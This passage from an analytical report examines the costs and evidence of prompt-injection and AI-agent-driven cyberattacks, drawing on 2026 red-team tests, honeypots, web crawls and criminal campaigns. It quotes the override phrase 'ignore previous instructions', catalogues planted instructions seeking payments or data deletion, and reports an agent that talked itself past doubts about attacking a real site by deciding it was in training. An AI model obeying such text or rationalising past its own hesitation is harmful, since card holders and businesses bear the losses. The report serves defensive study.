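Anthropic's browser test comes closest to testing copied attacks against a finished product. Professional red-teamers wrote attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic replayed them on newer models in 110 browser tasks. Without safeguards, 2.6% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1. With the full set of safeguards, none of 1,100 did. That is reassuring for a shop owner, but it doesn't show that a mass mailing would lose money. At the break-even success rate of 0.06%, 1,100 attempts would produce fewer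 than one success on average, so a test of this size could easily record none.

Deployers who use other companies' models have less information. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, covered only one route of attack and only attacks that OpenAI already knew about. Independent tests fill some of the gap. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, injections compromised an average of 19.6% of runs across many models. Newer or larger models were not always safer: injections compromised 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, 12.6% with GPT-5.4 and 8.4% with the small GPT-5-Nano.

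*AI Agents Fail Security Test* (Tech Times, June 2026) describes the AI Risk Quadrant, a review that rated the designs of 100 commercial and publicly available agents. According to the article, the reviewers scored each agent on how many ways an attacker could reach it, how much damage it could do and what controls it had. The headline claims that only 11% of agents survive a single hostile document, but nothing in the article's description of the review suggests that anybody sent the agents one. The 11% are the agents that combined high exposure to attack with strong defences. An agent that can only read a calendar would presumably fall outside that group because it has so little exposure, even though it would be one of the safest. The review is better evidence for its other finding, that coding and computer-use agents tend to combine wide access with thin controls.

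### What stops an attack from carrying over

The choice of model makes the biggest difference. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections hidden in documents that a model uses to write compliance paperwork. Three small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, followed 84% to 90% of the injections. GPT-4o followed 56% and Claude Sonnet 5 followed 11%.

The deployer's own instructions can help a weaker model resist attacks. *CounterSteer* (2026) took attacks that people had written against other models and replayed them on open-weight ones. When the agent's instructions included two warnings against obeying text in the data, 7% of the attacks worked, compared with 25% without the warnings. Either warning alone was nearly as effective as both. Most of the successful attacks came from one family of tricks. Disguises that attackers had designed to evade a particular detector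 worked elsewhere only about 0.4% of the time, so the work of beating one deployer's filter mostly doesn't help against the next.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) found that instructions made no visible difference to stronger models. Hand-written attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 failed every time, whether the instructions called all page content untrustworthy or told the model to follow any notice it saw. But each of these two trials had only 24 runs, and attacks that succeed one time in ten could fail 24 times in a row by chance.

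Tools and permissions limit an attack even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. A text written to get a refund achieves nothing at a shop whose agent can't issue refunds, and one written to get $500 fails at a shop with a $40 cap. An attacker can get around some of these limits by requesting something nearly every agent can do, such as sending an email. An approval step is harder to get around, because a person sees the payment before it goes out. The agents that Dziemian and colleagues tested acted without asking anyone, so the success rates from that competition don't apply to a shop where the owner checks each refund, though they do apply where the owner clicks "approve" out of habit or only reads the agent's summary afterwards.

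Providers can also make an attack useless for all their customers at once. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models so that the company could fix their weaknesses before wider release. Gray Swan passes attacks from its competitions to the developers of the models they beat. As a result, old attacks become less effective. Google DeepMind researchers report that fewer than 1% of the competition attacks now work on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Gray Swan has had to keep collecting new attacks, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

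But a mass mailing takes hours, and a fix may take days or weeks. In the invented example, the attacker earns back the $2,000 from a single mailing, so a fix that arrives a week later protects only against the next one. A filter that detects the same odd text in thousands of inboxes could act faster. Shops that run a downloaded model on their own server get neither the fix nor the filter unless they install a newer model or add a filter themselves.

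Customers of one product share its ordinary software flaws as well as its model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, July 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Any other extension in the same browser could fake a click by the user and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attacker didn't have to fool the model, so the model's resistance to prompt injection didn't help. Each victim had to install a malicious extension first, so this attack would spread more slowly than one sent by email.

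### Whether it helps to be unusual

Florêncio and Herley argued that careless people protect one another if they are careless in different ways. Differences between agents might protect small deployers in the same way. An unusual model offers little of this protection, at least if it is also weak, because attacks developed against strong models work on weak ones most of the time. Unusual tools, instructions and limits offer more, because an attacker has to change the text to suit them, which used to take a person's time.

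In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether AI can do this work instead. They built 100 scenarios in which agents had different tools, for jobs from tutoring to banking, and set 16 AI agents to attack each scenario. The attackers tried texts, saw how the target reacted, compared scores and left notes for one another. An attack succeeded if the target used a particular tool unrelated to its user's request.

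| Target | Weaker attacker, 150 tries | Strongest attacker, 150 tries | Strongest attacker, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

(The weaker attacker ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash and the strongest on Gemini 4 Argon.)

Differences between set-ups hardly protected the open-weight models, Kimi and DeepSeek, even from the weaker attacker. If each try costs ten cents, 150 tries cost $15, and the break-even value is about $15 for a deployment on DeepSeek, $23 on Gemini 3.8 Flash and $115 on Gemini 4 Argon. Attackers could then profit from adapting a text to a shop worth $40 to them if it ran on DeepSeek or Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not if it ran on Gemini 4 Argon. A shop worth $1,000 could be profitable to attack on any of the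 three.

The attackers also got better with practice. When they started with no record of earlier successes and couldn't keep one, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 tries in 35% of the scenarios. When they could save what had worked and use it on later scenarios, that fell to 5%. So even when the exact text of an attack doesn't work on another deployment, the method may, and each successful attack on an unusual shop makes the next shop easier to attack.

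These results probably overstate the danger to a working product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters that normally surround the Gemini models, and they chose mostly harmless goals, so the models' training against doing harm did little to protect them. In a separate test with harmful goals and all of Google's defences switched on, a similar attacker beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 scenarios. But this attacker had just 25 tries at each scenario and ran on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that was a weaker attacker than Gemini 4 Argon.

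The experiment also let the attackers try again as often as their budget allowed. A shop that received 150 strange emails in an afternoon might well notice, and Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. An attacker can avoid this by buying the product the shop uses, practising on that copy and sending the shop only the finished text. The attacker can't buy a copy of an agent that its owner put together alone, and this is probably the main benefit of having an unusual agent. But if that agent answers customers' emails, the attacker can learn something from each reply about how the last attempt went.

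## What reaches obscure machines and web-reading agents

Researchers picked the targets in these experiments, so the results can't show how often attackers go after a machine or an agent they have no special reason to pick. Other researchers have looked for that directly by setting up honeypots (decoy systems that record who attacks them and how), scanning the internet to count the agents a stranger could reach, or searching public web pages for instructions aimed at AI.

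### The first visitors

A new machine on the public internet attracts attention quickly. The company Pillar Security set up a decoy of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that runs on users' own computers and spread rapidly in January 2026. According to SecurityBrief UK, visitors who knew how OpenClaw's software communicates tried to exploit the decoy within minutes or hours. They tried to take over the service and showed little interest in the chatbot.

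Most visitors to such decoys only try to learn what they have reached. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* (2026) describes decoys posing as Ollama, a program that runs downloaded models on the user's own computer. The decoys recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 80,469 came from two IP addresses within eleven days. Requests from these addresses went to at least 73 model endpoints and usually said "hi" or asked how many states there are in the United States, probably to identify the model without setting off an alarm. Attempts to exploit more than 200 known software flaws had previously come from the same addresses, so GreyNoise thinks a professional was drawing up a list of targets. It attributes a smaller campaign against the same decoys to security researchers or bug-bounty hunters.

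Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* (2026) covers decoys that imitated Ollama, OpenClaw and two other kinds of AI server from late February to early June. The decoys received about 60,000 greetings and version checks from 235 addresses, and about 31,000 requests for the list of available models from roughly 1,000 addresses. None of these requests carried an exploit.

Attackers will find any machine that answers requests from the public internet, so a shop that runs one can't rely on going unnoticed, which was one of the three hopes behind "Nobody would bother with us." But to harm the owner, an attacker still has to find a weakness, use it and get something out of the machine. A probe that only sends "hi" does none of these. A shop that rents its agent from a company such as Gorgias has no agent server of its own for scanners to find.

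The totals are also a poor guide to the number of attackers. Two addresses produced 88% of GreyNoise's sessions, and two others sent Zenity's decoys about 44,000 greetings between them. Traffic varies greatly from one decoy to another. In five weeks of March and April 2026, a general-purpose decoy run by a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of internet attacks, received 52 requests that mentioned OpenClaw, Claude, OpenAI or Hugging Face. James Brine's *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)*, a report from decoy OpenClaw login pages, lists six attacks, all of low severity. The busier decoys answer as a model server would, which probably makes scanners return repeatedly.

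### From a greeting to a break-in

Some visitors go further and install their own software on the machine. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* (August 2026) describes attacks on decoys running several popular AI programs. One of these programs, LiteLLM, passes requests on to several AI companies and holds the owner's keys for all of them. It also lets users test a connection to a tool server, a program that gives an agent access to things like databases. A flaw in that feature let visitors run any command on the machine. Attackers used it to install software that mines cryptocurrency, and their script returned a normal reply so that the test appeared to have worked.

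Other attackers tried to steal the keys. LiteLLM keeps its master key in memory, not in a file, so a generic password-stealing tool wouldn't find it. These attackers queried the running program for the key by name, so they, or whoever wrote their tools, had evidently studied LiteLLM closely.

Wiz also found attacks on agents themselves, which it calls blind prompt injection. Attackers sent text to exposed agents to make them run a command that contacted the attackers' server. The attackers couldn't see an agent's answer, but the contact showed them that it would obey. They then had the agent download further commands, and the successful sessions ended with mining software on the machine. Wiz didn't capture the prompts, so it inferred the technique from the commands that the decoys ran.

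This is direct evidence that criminals attack obscure agents, but it covers only agents that accept messages from anyone on the internet. Wiz doesn't say how many attacks it saw. Its decoys also ran software with known flaws or default passwords, so the break-ins show what happens to neglected servers but don't measure how common such servers are.

The thieves in these cases took computing power and access to AI models, which they can use or sell no matter who the owner is. A cryptocurrency miner runs as well on a bicycle shop's server as on a bank's, and the attacker can collect the proceeds without a money mule. Cohen and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy AI servers over 40 days and traced some of them to a marketplace that resold access to hijacked servers. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes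 a supply chain in which criminals find exposed servers, check that they work and then sell the access. If a hijacked server passes requests to a commercial provider, the server's owner pays for the buyers' requests.

An exposed AI server therefore has some value as a target even if the business behind it has almost none. It may be worth only cents, like the infected computers Herley described. That is enough to justify an attack that a script can repeat on thousands of machines, but not one that takes an hour of someone's time.

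Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that some hijackers also ran their own agents through exposed AI servers to attack other people, without the owners' knowledge. Attackers began exploiting a serious LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure, before many businesses would have installed the fix.

### Looking for AI among the attackers

The attacks described so far were on AI systems, and most of the attackers could have been using ordinary scripts. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, made the first serious attempt to find out how many attackers were AI agents. Its paper *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoy servers that accepted remote logins and contained messages addressed to any language model reading them. One message told the model to run a meaningless command, "cat8193", before continuing its task. An ordinary attack script would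 ignore this. A human might run the command but would need several seconds to read and type, whereas the agents in Reworr and Volkov's own tests typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

The decoys in Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts in about three months, and eight of them showed signs of an AI agent. At least one of the eight was probably a person, because the replies often took more than ten seconds. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, Palisade's own commentary, concluded that agents were real but "not yet a significant force". By December 2025 the project's dashboard showed 16.6 million interactions, with 14 possible AI agents and three that had also passed a test of response time.

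Reworr and Volkov also made these servers easy to notice. They gave them names suggesting government defence work and listed them on Shodan and Censys, search engines for internet-connected machines. If anything, this should have attracted more AI attackers than an ordinary shop's server would get.

Three in 16.6 million is still weak reassurance today. The method catches only agents that obey a stranger's hidden instructions, and developers have spent two years training models not to. Agents can also learn to recognise decoys and leave before giving themselves away. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an attacking agent identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed the clues to look for, and 19% when they did not.

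The share of AI among scanners would also be tiny if attackers used AI only where it helped. A script can already guess passwords on millions of machines for almost no money, so attackers have no reason to pay for a model to do it. An agent becomes useful once the script has found a promising machine, and that use will be a very small part of a count dominated by password guesses.

Newer decoys test for AI in other ways. daily.dev's *Catching AI Red Teamers in the Wild* summarises how a decoy website caught an apparent agent within hours of going online. The visitor made 58 requests in 19 minutes, switched between tools, took fake passwords from the page's hidden comments and changed its approach partway through.

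Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that can identify an agent's model without fooling the agent with an injection. To get the decoy's fake passwords, the agent must first do something revealing, such as write a short report explaining a change to the system. Models word these reports differently. Those differences, together with the model names that many agents stated when the decoy required one, identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still helped to identify them. Honeypot operators could use this method to produce a much better count than Palisade's, but the 90% comes from experiments with known agents, not attackers on the internet.

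### How many agents a stranger can reach

Scanners can find real agents as easily as decoys. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 OpenClaw installations on the public internet on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys searched its records for web pages with the title that OpenClaw's control panel had under either of the project's two earlier names.

Other companies got very different numbers.

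- The security-rating company SecurityScorecard found 28,663 addresses with exposed control panels, as Techzine reported.
- Bitsight, a competitor, counted more than 30,000 installations between 27 January and 8 February, according to Penligent.
- SecurityScorecard's total had passed 135,000 by the time of Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, published on 12 February.
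- Censys confirmed 63,070 live installations on 31 March, according to CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

CyberDesserts sees a sharp fall since February and attributes it partly to security warnings. That may be right, but the companies used different counting methods, which could explain part of the difference between 135,000 and 63,070.

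These figures don't show how many agents were open to anyone. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* reports that most of the installations in the January count required an access token, which works like a password, so fewer than 10,820 of the 21,639 could have been open to anyone. SecurityScorecard judged that 12,812 of its 28,663 addresses had flaws that would let an attacker take control of the machine. But an attacker can exploit at least one of the serious flaws that Techzine describes only if the owner clicks on a malicious link, so the attacker would have to reach the owner as well as the machine.

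This exposure usually starts with a choice someone makes during installation. Zenity Labs explains that OpenClaw requires a login and accepts connections only from the computer it runs on unless the user changes the settings. Ollama also accepts only local connections by default, but it has no login, so anyone can use it once a user opens it to the internet. LiteLLM accepts outside connections by default and relies on the user to set a key. Many users leave a guessable key in place, and Zenity's decoy received 40 different keys from one IP address, including the common placeholder "sk-1234".

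Such software is widespread. In Wiz's survey of cloud customers, 63% of cloud environments contained a self-hosted AI model, though this figure doesn't measure how many organisations leave their models open.

In Herley's model, a targeted attacker struggles to find a visible sign that separates viable targets from the rest. An attacker who scans for agents can now identify tens of thousands of personal agents almost perfectly by the title of a web page, and can find out which model many of the other servers run by asking a one-line question. The attacker still can't tell from this whether an agent has access to a mailbox, a payment account or nothing at all, and so has to guess its value.

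### Instructions on public web pages

An agent that no scanner can reach may still read web pages that contain instructions for it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, the largest attempt to count such instructions, searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The researchers then checked the matches, partly by hand, and removed tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, concentrated on 285 of 24.8 million sites. Searches of Shodan and Censys found 3,312 more, bringing the total to 15,387.

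The researchers sorted them by purpose, and counted some of them under more than one.

| Main purposes | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI produce rubbish, such as random numbers | 8,469 | 55% |
| Stop AI from reusing personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 27% |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override the AI's instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 10% |
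| Run a harmful command, such as deleting a database | 157 | 1% |
| Steal information | 13 | 0.1% |

Most of these come from website owners who dislike AI crawlers or are playing jokes on them. About 1% are harmful if "harmful" means theft or destruction, and about 11% are if it also includes manipulating what an AI recommends. Requests for random numbers could waste a shop's money by making its agent useless for a task, but nobody profits from them. Nine of the 13 attempts at theft only asked for the agent's own instructions.

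Site operators had placed about 80% of the injections on their own pages, and only 1.4% were in comments and other posts by users. An agent that checks a well-known supplier's stock is therefore unlikely to find a stranger's instructions there, though the rate was higher on some shopping and job-listing sites. About two-thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. This suggests that the injections were meant to keep bots away more than to commit fraud, since a fraudster would probably have to keep moving to new pages.

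At the Common Crawl rate, an agent that read 100 random pages a day would meet an injection about once every three and a half years. Attempts at theft appeared on only ten pages, so the agent would meet one about every 3,000 years. These figures are certainly too optimistic, because the search missed injections in other languages and any that avoided the usual phrases, and agents don't choose pages at random. More seriously, crawlers can't read private email or documents. The bicycle shop's agent spends most of its time on customers' emails, and if an attacker emailed the same injection to 10,000 shops, none of those emails would appear in Common Crawl.

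Google searched Common Crawl too, and published similar findings in April 2026. It picked out suspicious phrases, had its Gemini model judge their intent, and had people check the results. Most of the instructions it found were pranks, attempts to get better treatment in AI search results, requests for AI to stay away, or harmless guidance for AI summaries. The few attempts to steal data were crude, and Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

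Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or several thousand. Google expects more and better attacks because agents can now do more, which makes them worth attacking, and because attackers' own agents reduce the cost of attacks.

Security companies that look for malicious pages report a more harmful mix of injections. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that 28.6% of the injections it detected tried to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% tried to destroy data and 6.2% tried to trigger unauthorised payments. It gave no total, and its text and chart give different figures (9.5% and 5.5%) for the share that tried to get past AI content checks. The company's products detect dangerous sites, so its sample probably contains a larger share of them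 than a general crawl does.

Unit 42 also classified injections by what would happen if an agent obeyed. One of its critical cases was a hidden line telling the agent to delete its database. Another case, found on two sites with "pumpkin" in their names, told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. The site owners may have meant either as a joke, and an agent with no database or payment account could not carry them out. A page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount looks much more like crime. It contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working.

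Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published in April, adds ten examples, including financial fraud and the theft of access keys. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared Forcepoint's findings with Google's and reported that neither had found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. But Forcepoint found the same wording on several sites, which suggested that somebody was using shared tools.

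### A three-dollar toll

By July there was better evidence of an organised campaign. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as documentation for programming software. The scammer filled the page with keywords so that it would appear when an agent searched for help installing software. In hidden text, the scammer told the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, and gave it a card payment link and a cryptocurrency address. The scammer repeated the false explanation in the page's data for search engines, which some agents may trust more than ordinary text. People who opened the page also saw a request for payment, so the scam didn't depend entirely on agents.

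Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar website. According to SC Media, other sites in the group carried requests for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. One was a fake runners' blog that Unit 42 had already listed in March, when it was pushing agents to buy a $45 pair of running shoes. So the campaign probably lasted at least four months.

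A second scam imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It used hidden text to instruct AI models to rank the fake site first and treat it as the official one. This could work on an agent that has no money, because the likely victim is the person who asks the agent for DeBank's web address.

The $3 toll suits a mass attack. The scammer doesn't need to know who owns an agent or how much the business earns, and a $3 payment would fall under the bicycle shop's $40 refund limit if that limit also applied to purchases. If the ten sites cost $150 to set up, fifty payments would cover the expense. In Zscaler's test, 4 of 26 models made the payment when they had a payment tool and no spending limit. If real agents used the same mix of models, the scammer would need about 325 visits from agents able to pay to collect them.

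Nobody knows whether the sites got that many. The cryptocurrency address had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam asked for, and Zscaler thinks those payments may have come from earlier attacks.

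## Campaigns run by AI agents against ordinary businesses

Most of the attackers who probed decoys and planted instructions on web pages in the first half of 2026 probably relied on scripts and copied text. Between September and November, three security companies described criminals who used AI agents to do almost all the work of breaking into businesses. The criminals had all left a server or control panel open to the internet, so researchers could read the agents' instructions and logs and, in two cases, see what the operator had paid for the models. The agents attacked websites, databases and payment systems, not the victims' own AI agents. The campaigns are therefore evidence about whether ordinary businesses, with or without agents of their own, have become worth attacking.

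### Twenty-seven companies in six days

Gambit Security, an Israeli company, recovered one operator's server and reconstructed a campaign against online retailers that began in July. Sela (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* that the operator launched 105 attack projects between 10 and 15 September alone and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees.

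The operator used three free, open-source programs. Strix searched websites for weaknesses. Cairn took a target and an objective, such as administrator access, and kept working until it succeeded, ran out of time or was stopped. Hermes coordinated the campaign and did some of the hacking. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) explains that Cairn's agents post every fact they discover on a shared board and use those facts to decide what to try next. A person can add hints to the board but doesn't have to.

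The operator did little of the work. Hermes's logs contain 1,951 prompts typed by a person, only a few for each target, and most were short instructions in Chinese. If each prompt took two minutes, including reading the previous answer, the operator spent about 65 hours on them. That time would cost $2,200 at the US wage of $34 an hour that Heiding and colleagues used for phishing. Sela estimates that the models cost between $12,000 and $18,000 over seven weeks. The two minutes are a guess and leave out setup time, but even if the labour cost several times $2,200, it would have cost less than the models. In Herley's account of targeted attacks, by contrast, labour was the main cost.

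The $25 in Sela's title is the average cost of a scan for weaknesses, not of a break-in. In the operator's own review of costs, the mean was $25.46 over 101 completed scans, with a range from $3.13 to $79.31. Many scans don't lead to a break-in.

Sela's other figures suggest that the operator probably spent roughly $50 to $215 on model usage for each compromised company. The operator had spent $7,005.71 by 25 August, so the remaining three weeks cost about $5,000 to $11,000. Six days' share of that is $1,400 to $3,100, or $50 to $120 for each of the 27 companies. If the operator also paid for an earlier scan of all 105 targets, at $25 each, that would add about $100 per compromised company.

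The success rate is less certain. Twenty-seven out of 105 is about one in four, but Gambit couldn't analyse 57 of the projects because the operator had deleted them. Some targets had also been scanned with Strix first, so the operator already knew about weaknesses there. An attacker without that knowledge would presumably succeed less often.

Gambit counted at least 600,000 unexpired payment cards among the stolen data, all from two companies. Constantin (2026), in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, reports that Gambit also confirmed skimmers at 19 of the named victims and found them on more than 100 other websites. A skimmer is a script that copies card details as a customer types them, so a thief can use one to make money from a shop that stores no card numbers.

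The victims included a major US airline and a Fortune 500 hospitality company, but also a wine retailer and a bicycle retailer. The agents destroyed data at the bicycle retailer while cleaning up after themselves. The attacker had nothing to gain from this, and a spending limit on the shop's own agent would not have prevented it.

Sela calls the findings interim and allows for some errors. Part of the evidence is the agents' own reports of success, and language models sometimes report successes that didn't happen. Gambit accepted the reports it couldn't check because the ones it could check against stolen data or live skimmers had been accurate.

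### Twelve hundred shops

Gambit's findings led Snorre Fagerland of NorForge, another security company, to search for Cairn control panels that their operators had left open. He found more than 20 that looked malicious, along with others that belonged to legitimate security testers. Fourteen of the malicious-looking panels, which held more than 1,100 attack projects in total, appeared to belong to one Chinese-speaking group or person. Fagerland says the aim was to gain lasting access to shops' payment systems and make money from it later.

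For *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), Reuters read the panels independently and identified some of the victims, including the farm-equipment maker Deere, the engine maker Cummins and the home-appliance maker SharkNinja. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), the fullest version of the story, reports that the agents tried more than 1,200 websites in about three weeks, starting on 25 September, and got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. The operator's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours.

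Fagerland estimated that the models cost about $5,000. That works out as follows:

- $5,000 / 1,200 sites = about $4 per attempt
- 100 companies / 1,200 sites = about one success in 12
- $4.17 / (1/12) = a break-even value of about $50

In the invented example of 10,000 deployments, one attempt in 12 also succeeded. If attackers break even on deployments worth $50, attacks on the deployments worth $40 would lose money, but attacks on those worth $1,000 would return 20 times their cost.

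The $50 break-even value is much less certain than it looks. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) explains that NorForge had no record of how many tokens the agents used. It estimated a cost of about $5 per project, including failed and interrupted ones, and a success rate of about 10%. It also warned that operators had different ideas of when a project was complete. But the estimate could be far off without changing the result for middling targets. If the models cost five times as much, the break-even value would be $250, and attacking a shop worth $1,000 would still be profitable.

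At the $60 an hour that an American penetration tester earns, the same 23 hours of work would have cost $1,380. If each of the 11 failures took as long as the success, the attacker would need to earn more than $16,000 from each successful break-in to cover the cost. A human expert would probably work faster or give up sooner, so this overstates how much more a person would cost. Even so, an attacker would be unlikely to pay someone to spend 23 hours on an ordinary shop with only a one-in-12 chance of success.

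The victims' answers to reporters confirm that at least some of the break-ins happened, but they also suggest that the total of a hundred is less impressive than it sounds. SharkNinja said the intruder had reached a standalone site that held only product-support information. Cummins said it was investigating a website run by a supplier. Deere said it had fixed the problem and had seen no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged that the agents had got in. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the attacker had taken from anyone.

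### The companies behind the checkout

In November an operator used the same free programs to attack the companies that process shops' payments. SOCRadar, which sells information about cyberthreats, found the operator's server open on the internet and published its analysis on 30 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026), the operator first screened the websites of 188 merchants in risky businesses such as online pharmacies and betting, to find which companies received their customers' full card details. Strix then examined 26 payment and affiliate providers between 17 and 25 November.

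Strix ran 28 times and found 105 weaknesses, only three of them critical. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors*, reports that the first 24 runs cost $75.77, or $3.16 each. These runs again only scanned systems, without breaking into them. SOCRadar believes with medium confidence that Cairn's agents later carried out the thefts, but the cost of running them is unknown.

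The low price came largely from the November operator's choice of model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The September operator had run Strix in August on more expensive models, first GLM 5.2 and later DeepSeek V4 Pro. The scans in that operator's cost review, which were probably Strix's, cost eight times as much. The November runs used an average of about 266 million tokens each, more than five times the limit in AISI's shorter security tests, where a single attempt with a leading model could cost nearly $60.

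Safety training did little to stop either operator. Hermes ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, after newer Anthropic models had refused the September operator's requests. *185 тысяч карт с CVV-кодами оказались в открытом доступе. Их похитили ИИ-агенты* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report about the theft of 185,000 cards with their security codes, says that in November the agent once questioned whether it was allowed to attack a real website, then persuaded itself that it was in a training environment and carried on. None of the 28 runs ended in a refusal, and the operator moved the last four to a version of the model that its supplier described as less likely to refuse.

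SOCRadar confirmed break-ins or exposed data at eight organisations and counted 737,793 different card numbers from three payment processors. Of these cards, 400,250 had not expired, and 184,965 came with their security codes. The theft was as lopsided as the one in September. Nearly all the card numbers came from two companies, a Spanish payment platform (545,165) and a British payment gateway (191,123).

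The same campaign also included password guessing, an older mass method. ThreatRoundup reports that the operator generated about 129.6 million username and password combinations for payment and betting sites, and the surviving logs contain no successful login from any of them. Guessing on that scale takes almost no effort, but neither does defending against it. The agents, by contrast, found weaknesses that differed from one company to the next.

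The November campaign poses a different kind of threat to a small shop than the other two. The thief used merchants to find their processors. A processor holds the payments of many shops at once, as Antipov points out, so it made no difference whether a particular shop was worth robbing. A customer could lose card details without anyone breaking into the shop. Hetzel and colleagues raised the same possibility about shared suppliers. A bicycle shop wouldn't have been on a list of risky merchants, but it may well share a processor with some that were.

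### One operator or several

The September and October campaigns look alike. Both operators wrote short prompts in Chinese, attacked online shops and used Cairn with DeepSeek models and some form of Claude. Gambit published its findings on 22 September and took steps to have the first operator's servers shut down, and the second campaign began three days later. The same person may have started again on new servers. But many criminals speak Chinese and the programs are free, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the operators are the same. Neither Sela nor Snorre says they are, and Gambit does not link its campaign to any known group or country.

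The November operator is more likely to be somebody else, since the prompts were in English and the targets were processors instead of shops. However, the November server shared two programs and a model with the September one. SOCRadar has low confidence in any judgement about who the operator was.

Several attackers are running campaigns like this. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three separate attackers using Cairn. Claims Journal reports that, of the other attackers Fagerland observed, one stole a large number of card details and another tried to make agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange. In August, Gambit had already described Russian-speaking extortionists who used the AI coding tool Cursor to break into seven organisations.

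If one person ran both the September and October campaigns, there are fewer independent examples of this kind of attack than the headlines suggest. It would also mean that exposure and the loss of the servers delayed the operator by only a few days.

### What a break-in cost

| | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 105 projects in six days | over 1,200 sites in three weeks | 26 providers in nine days |
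| Organisations compromised | at least 27 | over 100 | 8 |
| Model cost per attempt | $25 per scan | about $4 | about $3 per scan |
| Model cost per compromised organisation | about $50–215 | about $50 | $29 or more |
| Cards known to be stolen | at least 600,000 | unknown | 737,793 |

(The $29 divides the $230 that the November operator's model account had spent by eight, and leaves out the agents that carried out the thefts.)

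These costs are far below the about $670 needed for a complete takeover of AISI's simulated company network. The comparison favours the criminals because many of them stopped at a single website and counted that as a success. They also used much cheaper models.

The table covers almost only the cost of model use. The October operator also had to rent servers for 14 panels, compile a list of shops and test whether their checkouts worked. The November operator sent traffic through 3,537 proxies, intermediary machines that hide where a connection comes from. Somebody also had to learn the programs, open accounts with model providers and read the results. If the October operator's other costs equaled the model costs, the break-even value would double to $100.

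A successful break-in may also earn nothing. In September, two of the 27 compromised companies supplied all the cards that Gambit counted. If the same proportion of October's victims yielded money, each of those would have to bring in about $675 to cover the models alone, or $1,350 to cover the other costs as well. The $1,000 that a success earned in the middle group of the invented example would cover the models but not all the costs. Skimmers would lower the amount needed from each victim because they can earn money at shops with no stored cards, but nobody has published what the skimmers collected.

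But the costs look tiny relative to the number of cards. The September operator could have recovered even $18,000 by selling 600,000 cards for three cents each. In November, selling the cards with security codes for an average of an eighth of a cent each would have covered the $230. Selling the cards from two rich victims can cover the cost of hundreds of failed attempts on everyone else, and the operator can't tell at the start which two they will be.

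### The attackers still chose their targets

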